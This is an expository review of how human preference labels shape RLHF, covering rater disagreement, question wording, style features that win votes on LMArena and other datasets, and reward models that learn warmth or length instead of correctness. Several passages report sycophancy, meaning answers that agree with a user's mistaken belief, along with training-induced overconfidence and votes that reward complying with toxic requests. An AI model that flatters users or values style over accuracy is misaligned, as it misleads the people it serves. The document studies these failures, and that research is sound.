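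The researchers then compared the raters' ranking with those of the models by calculating the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones. On Anthropic's data, the two reward models that the team had trained scored 14% and 21%, so they had picked up much of the raters' ranking. The assistants trained with those reward models had not picked up much of it. The one based on the open model Llama 3 went from 69% before training to 71% after, a change well within the margin of error, and the one based on Mistral went from 39% to 44%.

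This test may make RLHF look worse than it is, because Buyl and colleagues asked the assistants which of two ready-made answers was better, whereas RLHF trains an assistant to write good answers. Razeghi (2026) makes this point more generally in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. An assistant shows how it applies a principle through what it writes. For example, it might ask the user a question instead of answering at once, an option that a fixed pair of answers may not include. An assistant could therefore judge answers badly and still have learned from the raters how to write good ones.

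### Changing the question changes the choice

If instructions leave so much open, a small change of wording might shift what raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game that let them control what people valued. A vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants first learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

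Even raters who agree on all the values can compare paths in two ways. They can add up the points scored along each path or judge how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose path 1 spends three moves driving away from the destination and collects two coins, while path 2 spends three moves driving straight towards it. Path 1 scores −1 and path 2 scores −3. If raters count points, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% chance that they prefer path 1. But path 1 also leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination, which outweighs its two-point lead and makes it four points worse overall. If raters compare each path with the best possible play, the chance that they prefer path 1 falls to 2%. A developer who assumes the wrong method will misread what the raters value.

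Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one method or the other. Displaying the relevant number next to each path worked for both methods, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate the number themselves also worked for both, with ten people in each group.

The third way was to change only the question that groups of nine were asked. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but statistically significant shift towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved choices slightly towards judging the driving, but that shift could have been due to chance. Systems trained on answers to the reworded questions played near-perfectly more often than those trained on answers to the neutral one.

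Raters are not always this easy to steer. People who learned to count points in one game kept doing so when they rated paths in another, but those who learned to judge the driving did not, perhaps because the harder calculation had tired them out. In a version of the game involving luck, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected results. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of decisions, which the researchers had not intended.

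The groups were tiny and judged toy vehicles, and conversations have no points table. But the two methods roughly correspond to two questions a rater could ask about the business plan. "Which answer would make this user feel better?" is about the immediate outcome and favours A, while "Which answer is better advice?" favours B. A rater might sincerely choose A for the first question and B for the second without any change in what they care about. A rater asked "Which answer do you prefer?" has to guess which of the two the developer meant.

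### What divides raters

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree about ordinary requests. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each). They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one felt strongly. Raters were divided over 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

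The researchers read a sample of 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the raters' disagreement. A pair could belong to several categories, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
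| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The first four rows concern style. Length played a part in around two-fifths of the pairs raters disagreed on. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Errors in the answers played a smaller part. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' mistakes.

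This conclusion has some weak points. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters, so they may have blamed an obvious difference in length when the rater was reacting to something else. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6). The table covers only pairs that divided raters, so it doesn't show how much style influences choices that raters agree on. It also has no row for warmth, so a disagreement over A and B might count as taste or as an error that one rater missed.

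Standard reward models don't detect when raters disagree about a pair of answers. On HelpSteer2, one such model scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. The model therefore treated strongly divided pairs much more like clear wins than ties. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between scores could signal that raters might disagree. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

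The researchers then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range signaling disagreement. These models scored up to 0.65 on the same test and picked the preferred answer about as accurately as before. A score of 0.65 is better than guessing, but such a model would still miss many pairs on which raters disagree.

Later work casts doubt on whether the disagreements are matters of taste. A rater with a taste for short answers would prefer them fairly consistently. But in the data Ghafouri and colleagues checked, one person's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. If individual raters are this inconsistent, their inconsistency must also cause some of the disagreement between raters.

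The inconsistencies appeared even among raters who had passed attention checks, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. Age, politics and personality explained almost none of them, which means a developer can't get rid of the problem by recruiting a different kind of person. However, choosing between two answers side by side may be easier to do consistently than scoring single items.

### Splitting empathy into parts

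The taxonomy does not include warmth, but researchers who study emotional support have measured something close to it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, a larger group of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 specific questions, drawn from four questionnaires, about the helper's replies.

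The researchers used a version of kappa (κ) that treats a near miss on the scale as partial agreement. For half of the 21 questions, κ between experts was above 0.58. Experts agreed most about behaviour visible in the text, such as giving practical advice (0.77) or asking about the other person's experiences (0.76). They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences (0.29).

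Agreement between crowd workers and experts was far lower, with a median of 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three took the reply as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, or showing understanding.

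Of the 21 questions, the crowd workers agreed most with the experts on the one most directly about warmth: does the response "express or allude to warmth, compassion, concern"? Agreement there was 0.70, higher than between any two of the experts. On how "cared for" the reply would make someone feel, it was only 0.14. Ordinary raters can apparently recognise warm wording when asked to look for it, but they differ from experts about how it will affect the reader. Some of the difference may have other causes, since the two questions came with different conversations and rating scales, and the workers who answered the first had an hour of training.

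Splitting a judgment into parts also doesn't guarantee that people judge them separately. One questionnaire asks whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The experts' ratings on these questions were so closely correlated that Kumar and colleagues consider many of the questions redundant. The correlation could be a halo effect, or the words may mean nearly the same thing.

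The language models' ratings came close to the experts'. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a few worked examples in its instructions, matched the experts' middle rating with a median κ of 0.60. That makes it a good substitute for experts on this task, but experts may not be the right people to imitate. For six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd workers agreed with these ratings more than the experts did, with a median κ of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowd workers and the people seeking support may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. If the agreement is real, the crowd workers were better judges of how a reply feels to the person who receives it, even though they scored worse by the experts' standard.

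### When is a disagreement an error?

Whether a crowd worker is wrong about empathy depends on what the rating is for. Kraus and Kroll sort rating tasks by how much they depend on the person doing them. The least dependent tasks ask for facts that anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document, where a different answer is a mistake. Tasks in the middle ask about patterns that guidelines can define fairly well but that leave some ambiguous cases, such as what a blurry picture shows. The most dependent tasks ask for judgments that draw on a person's own background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. For these, Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping and studying the disagreement, and they warn that rigid definitions can suppress the understanding that raters were hired for.

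Choosing between two AI answers often involves both questions of fact and questions of judgment. If a nervous person asks for feedback on a business plan, for example, the rater has to check whether the plan contains a cost error and decide how much reassurance the person needs, which sensible people disagree about. The rater gives one verdict on both, so a developer can't discard raters' mistakes about the costs while keeping their disagreements about reassurance.

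Detailed instructions may remove a disagreement that was more than confusion, so they aren't a reliable test of whether raters were only confused. In the Twitter experiment, the guidelines told people to set their opinions aside. The rise in agreement shows that they complied, but they may have held the same differing opinions as before.

Repeating the question a week later is a better test, because a real difference in taste should still be there. But it misses the rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Ghafouri and colleagues would treat that as a fault in the question, which developers should fix by rewording it. A week may also be too short to reveal slow changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the usual methods treat every label as a noisy reading of one fixed preference. If months of stressful work gradually change what raters prefer, their choices could look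 stable from one week to the next and still differ from those they would have made at the start.

For the business plan, a developer could show the cost error to the raters who chose A and ask them to choose again. Those who switch to B had made a mistake by their own standards, and more time or a checklist might have prevented it. Others may stay with A because they think a nervous beginner needs encouragement first and can correct the figures later. More careful reading won't change their minds, so the developer has to decide whether the assistant should follow their priorities or someone else's.

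## Which features of an answer win the rater's vote

A developer can show a few raters the cost error and ask them to choose again, but a preference dataset may hold more than a hundred thousand labels, and the raters are usually no longer available. The developer can still find patterns in the labels, such as winning answers being warm, confident or neatly laid out more often than losing ones.

Researchers have often looked for such patterns by listing features in advance, such as length or politeness, and checking whether each one predicts the winner. This misses any feature that nobody thought to list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find features without a list. They applied it to seven public datasets and concentrated on five:

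- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer;
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness;
- PRISM, whose conversations are often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion;
- Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction as PRISM's, to start conversations about values;
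- Reddit comments, written by people, where the comment with far more upvotes counts as the winner.

The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may decide those votes and their method is unlikely to detect it. Their results therefore apply to open-ended requests, where the manner of an answer can influence the vote most.

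### Finding features without a list

The method has four steps.

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ, but people can't read it.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these differences from just 32 numbers, of which only about four are non-zero for a typical pair. It has to describe each pair by a few differences that recur throughout the dataset. Each of the 32 numbers is a feature, positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.
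3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate with the autoencoder's numbers, which on average was true of about 20 of the 32.
4. A regression estimates how well each feature predicts the rater's choice once length is taken into account.

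The regression uses the logistic function again:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

$z$ is the value of the feature for this pair, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight γ captures any preference for longer answers, so β measures what the feature adds beyond length. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a change in win rate. A value of +19% means that an answer's predicted chance of winning is 19 percentage points higher if it has more of the feature than the other answer, rather than less. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one with more of the feature has roughly a 60–40 advantage.

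A few named features predict raters' judgments much better in some datasets than in others. Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on these features with those of a reward model given the full text. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what predictably influenced Anthropic's raters. Some of what they miss may be correctness, which is hard to detect from the answers alone, and some may be impressions that raters struggle to name.

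Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and GPT-5 compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. In that comparison, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature on which the two answers differed, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. So raters often mention real differences between the answers, but as with the students who disliked the cold instructor's accent, what they describe can be real without being the reason for their judgment.

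### A label can only measure what differs

A feature is a measurable preference if the paired answers differ in it, because only then can the labels show whether raters favor it. It is an expressed preference if it also predicts which answer raters choose. For example, if both answers in every pair of business advice are equally warm, no number of labels can show whether raters like warmth.

The way developers produce the answers largely determines what they can measure. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, with settings that made the output more varied. They differ in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which had to write four answers expressing diverse values. These are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. The labels therefore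 measure different things, even though raters got the same instruction. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying for labels, because the first three steps of the method don't use them.

Even an expressed preference is only a correlation, and its name can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Raters probably disliked the change of subject. For example, someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability wherever it comes up, including in answers to people who asked about it.

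### What wins, and where

The table gives some of the larger effects that Movva and colleagues found, all after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without critique | +12% |
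| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions | +36% |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44% |

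Several rows seem to count against the blunt answer B, though the optimism result is less relevant than it looks. On Reddit, encouragement beats guidance, and in Community Alignment, optimism without critique wins. The fuller description of the optimism feature is "frames things optimistically and idealistically, omitting social and systemic critique". The losing answers tended to bring in society's failings, which differs from pointing out a mistake in the user's own plan. As with sustainability, raters may have been rejecting a digression.

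The Reddit result is closer to the business plan, because encouragement there takes the place of advice. But the feature also covers personal anecdotes, which can be informative when they come from someone who has been through the same trouble. On the same site, concise and direct advice gained 31 points, three times as much as encouragement.

The uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF has a similar problem. It combines honest doubt ("this depends on your tax situation") with failure to answer at all, since both replace a direct answer with hesitation. Raters are right to penalise evasive replies, but Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from these labels to avoid expressing any uncertainty. They also note earlier evidence that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

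The same style can help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. For a direct comparison, a language model judged up to 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset on the same set of features. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, was a strong advantage on LMArena, but on PRISM it was the largest disadvantage of any feature compared. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's raters preferred answers that didn't.

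These reversals could come from different people, different questions or different answers, and the analysis doesn't separate them. The questions alone might explain a lot. A joke that suits a casual question on LMArena would be irritating in a conversation about abortion, and the same person might vote for informality in the first case and against it in the second. When developers mix several datasets in training, as they often do, the labels for informality partly cancel out, and the model gets no record of the circumstances in which raters liked it.

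LMArena's strongest effect, the 31-point penalty for refusing, concerns what an answer does more than how it sounds. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found models correctly refusing toxic requests while their rivals complied, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the answers that complied. A vote can therefore reward an answer for giving people exactly what they asked for and still be a poor guide for training.

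### Directness, politeness and cheer

Movva and colleagues found only two preferences that held across the datasets. Raters favored direct, concrete answers that stay on topic, and they favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs. The first preference concerns substance, which suggests that raters don't mainly reward pleasant manners. But it isn't always the stronger of the two, since in Community Alignment plain paragraphs hurt an answer more than directness helped it.

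Friendliness on its own had little effect in HH-RLHF, where expressions of affirmation and good wishes changed the win rate by 0%. Substantive advice beat brief, enthusiastic affirmation by 6 points. A neutral tone without profanity gained 14 points, which suggests that raters punished rudeness more than they rewarded extra friendliness.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the same data with simpler tools. They scored each answer's sentiment from very negative to very positive and counted its politeness markers. Sentiment had a correlation of about 0.017 with being chosen, and politeness about −0.007, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Sentiment therefore accounted for roughly 0.03% of the variation in raters' choices. Joy was the most common emotional tone in both chosen and rejected answers, but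 chosen answers had slightly more joy and rejected ones slightly more anger.

Those correlations may understate the influence of tone. Oprea and Bâra pooled all the answers, so differences in tone between topics, such as a birthday party and a funeral, add variation unrelated to the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers within each pair. Oprea and Bâra also report an average length of about 950 characters, which is long for a single reply in this dataset, so they seem to have measured whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so measuring all of the text would shrink any difference in tone between winner and loser.

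Features that predict little separately can also matter in combination. Oprea and Bâra trained reward models with and without information about each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. With this information, their best model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, up from 72%, although none of the four features clearly separated winners from losers by itself. Warmth might work the same way, helping in a reply to a nervous beginner and making no difference in a reply about spreadsheet formulas. Its average effect across the whole dataset would then be near zero even if it decided many votes in the first kind of conversation.

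### Confident errors and agreeable answers

In the earlier study *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A false statement is harder to notice than a short answer because finding it takes knowledge or research.

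Confidence makes errors even harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers with different degrees of assertiveness and asked raters to mark the mistakes. Raters perceived fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than the accuracy of those answers justified. So a developer who distrusts overall preferences and asks about accuracy separately would still get labels that favour the confident answer.

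Movva and colleagues' results suggest that raters reward confidence only in some settings. Definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit, but answers with definitive opinions lost 8 points on PRISM, where the subjects were often political or religious. Refusals to give any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points on PRISM, so its raters seem to have wanted a model that engages with the subject without taking sides. The study didn't test whether confident answers hide mistakes, because the researchers had removed the questions with objectively correct answers.

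An answer is also more likely to win a rater's vote if it matches the user's views, as Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 when they examined part of HH-RLHF for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In a separate test, people usually preferred correct answers to convincingly written ones that endorsed the user's mistaken belief, but they chose the sycophantic answer often enough that a developer couldn't count on them to prefer the truth.

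The newer analysis neither confirms nor refutes this. None of the features that Movva and colleagues list for any dataset amounts to "agrees with the user", but their method compares the two answers without using the prompt, and agreement depends on what the user said. Whether "Yes, that's a sound plan" is sycophantic or accurate depends on whether the plan has a cost error. When the researchers gave a predictor the prompts as well as the answers, it improved very little on most datasets but more noticeably on HH-RLHF, the one that Sharma and colleagues had studied. Something about how answers fit their prompts influenced those raters, and it may have been agreement with the user.

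### Subtracting style from a ranking

LMArena's votes have a second use. The site ranks models by them, and companies advertise their positions. In 2024 the research group that ran it, LMSYS, tried to find out how much of a model's rank came from its style. The ranking used the Bradley–Terry formula, with one strength score for each model. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the researchers added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists:

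$$P(\text{model } a \text{ beats model } b) = \sigma(s_a - s_b + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the models' strengths, and each $z$ measures how much more of one stylistic feature the first answer has. For length, this measure starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words), but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The researchers then rescaled the features so that their weights γ were comparable. If voters tend to favour long answers from any model, the weight for length accounts for this, so a model's strength no longer includes the votes it won by being wordy.

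Length mattered by far the most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one that is longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers, wins 56% of the time. An answer that has more lists by one standard deviation wins only 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

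The weights for formatting look too small to fit the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found on the same site, also after controlling for length. The two analyses differ in several ways, including the votes they used, but the most important difference is probably that LMSYS gave every model its own strength score, while Movva and colleagues didn't account for which model wrote an answer. If better models also use more headings and lists, some of the 19-point advantage comes from the quality of their answers rather than the formatting.

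Small weights can still move a model a long way if its style is unusual and its rivals are close. These are some of the ranks before and after LMSYS controlled for all four features (models can share a rank):

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
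| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the larger ones. This matched a suspicion among users. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Users had informally noticed something that the ranking didn't show, although the ranking was itself based on other people's impressions.

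In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. A Google model sorted answers into five classes, from "very negative" (dismissive, angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic), and the researchers counted emojis. In head-to-head votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative.

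Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The site, now called Arena, suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where a polite refusal is the worse answer.

Most of the advantage of a cheerful tone disappears once the regression accounts for length, formatting and the strength of the model. The weights for a very positive tone (0.029) and a negative tone (−0.043) were both much smaller in size than the weight for length (0.238). Emojis had practically no effect (−0.004). Still, adjusting for tone as well as formatting changed the models' ranking. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more subdued, rose. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena described the Llama model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have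 made this clearer.

LMArena's own examples show how hard it is to separate tone from quality. Its sample of a negative tone is a reply to a riddle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The reply scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and concludes that she has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A visitor who voted against this reply might have objected to the scolding or to the arithmetic. Both LMSYS and LMArena acknowledge that style may go along with quality that the regression can't observe. For example, a model that reasons through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more often right.

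The site has since added an optional ranking, described in Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), that combines votes with the share of models' claims that are true, checked against credible online sources. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between votes and factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. This doesn't prove that voters ignore the truth, because they have good reason to mark down a model that refuses to answer, even though it makes no false claims and so scores perfectly for factuality.

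### When style is part of the answer

An answer's position on the screen can influence votes but doesn't make the answer better, so its effect doesn't belong in a ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began correcting in May 2026 for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of session.

Formatting and tone are harder to classify, because they can be useful in themselves. One answer in Community Alignment listed the stops on a long cycling trip along the Californian coast, and the rater chose it because the list "helps me better read and understand the route planned". A ranking that subtracts the benefit of lists would take about as much credit from this answer as from a two-sentence reply broken into bullet points to look thorough. A style-controlled ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long and equally formatted,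 which is useful to know but isn't the same as ranking them by substance.

Raters also disagree about which features help. Lists had a large advantage overall in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues found that raters differed more over lists versus paragraphs than over any other feature. They estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, so an assistant that always writes lists would give those raters a format they like less.

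The value of kindness also depends on the situation. It may help a panicking speaker take in advice, but it ruins the answer for someone who has asked to be roasted. A correlation can't show whether kindness improves an answer, because the same friendly sentence might accompany good advice in one pair of answers and replace it in another.

A more direct approach is to change the manner of an answer while keeping its content fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. For the business plan, a developer could use answer C, the warm one that mentions the cost error. Raters who choose C over B are rewarding warmth that doesn't leave the user less informed. Raters who choose A over C have either missed the error or prefer an answer that doesn't mention it. In the original comparison, A and B differ in both warmth and substance. The same is true of most pairs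 in HH-RLHF and LMArena, which are whatever two answers the models wrote.

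## What a reward model infers from an unexplained choice

A reward model learns from pairs like these, and several explanations of the raters' choices may fit them equally well. Suppose that in every pair of a large dataset, one answer is both warmer and more correct than the other, and raters choose it 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer should score 1.1 points more than its rival, because σ(1.1) is 0.75. Let the reward model calculate its score as

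$$r = w_{\text{warm}} \times \text{warmth} + w_{\text{correct}} \times \text{correctness}$$

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Any two weights that add up to 1.1 fit the labels perfectly, but they give very different predictions for the business plan, where answer A is warm and wrong and answer B is cool and right.

| Weight on warmth | Weight on correctness | Warm, correct answer beats cool, wrong one | A beats B |
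|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.1 | 75% | 25% |

All three reward models have the same average training penalty, 0.56 per label, and a million more labels of the same kind wouldn't separate them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

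Real datasets contain some pairs in which the warmer answer is wrong, but a few of them may not help much. Suppose they make up 2% of the data, and raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time both in these pairs and in the rest. The model that scores only correctness then predicts 75% of all choices, and the model that scores only warmth predicts 74%. A developer comparing the two would see a difference of one percentage point and might well ignore it.

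### When two features usually go together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much harm a strong correlation between two qualities in the training data does. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that includes ratings of each answer's truthfulness and of how well it follows instructions. They generated preference labels from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of answer pairs in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested the models on similar pairs and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

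| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reversed pairs are evidently harder to begin with, since accuracy is lower on them even when the training data had no correlation. But as the correlation rises, accuracy falls by 6.7 points on the reversed pairs and by only 1.7 on the similar ones. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which would miss most of this drop in accuracy. The correlation between the two qualities in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is realistic.

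Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that raters have often written the prompts themselves. Someone who wants reassurance about a business plan will probably write an anxious message and choose the reassuring answer. The labels on anxious messages would then come mostly from people who like reassurance, and would contain little information about what an anxious person who wants blunt criticism would choose. In a simulation based on HH-RLHF, the researchers matched raters' aims (helpfulness or harmlessness) perfectly to the type of prompt. When a rater with one aim then judged the other type of prompt, the reward models got just under 55% of pairs right, hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers had given the models each rater's aim.

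### What breaks the tie

If the labels don't settle which feature matters, the result depends partly on which one the model learns most easily. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and 25 of Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in 20 of its dataset's 25 subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted a rater's choice with and without training on that choice. A large difference means the model had memorised the choice and couldn't have worked it out from other pairs.

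They then tested which of 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and flattery, helped explain these results. On PRISM, the most important factor was which of the 21 language models had written each answer. Raters liked some models better than others, and the reward model learned to recognise their writing. It did badly on new pairs where a rater had preferred an answer from an unpopular model. Whether an answer complied with the request also made a large difference, but most of the sycophancy features made little difference.

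Training also improved predictions most on pairs where the rater had a strong preference. Verhoeven and colleagues think a good reward model should do the opposite, predicting the obvious cases from general rules and memorizing only the difficult ones. On PRISM, the training procedure took preference strength into account, which may have contributed to this pattern, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the procedure did not use preference strength. The reward model had only about a billion parameters, but a larger one from the same family led to the same conclusions.

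A reward model can detect a familiar writing style, length and compliance without checking an answer's reasoning, but it has to follow the arithmetic to detect the error in the business plan. If warmth predicts the raters' choices about as well as correctness does, the model will probably learn to reward warmth first.

The other influence is what the model learned before it saw any labels. A reward model starts out as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of starting model still affects the reward model's scores after training. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends",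 while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom". One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, and the Gemma model still ranked "Love" first while the Llama model ranked "Freedom" first.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many pairs.

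This evidence covers only single-word answers to grand questions, and a reward model that scores the word "love" highly won't necessarily do the same for a warm reply about a business plan. But it shows that two developers can train on the same labels and get different reward models. The starting model would have even more influence in the invented dataset, where the labels don't determine how to divide the 1.1 points between warmth and correctness.

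### Testing reward models with altered answers

Changing one feature of an answer and seeing how the score changes is a direct way to find out what a reward model has learned. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to have more of it, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any traces that rewriting leaves should be present in both.

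Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged all the pairs except those testing vagueness, which used questions about language research and which the researchers judged themselves.

| Feature added | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer |
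|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

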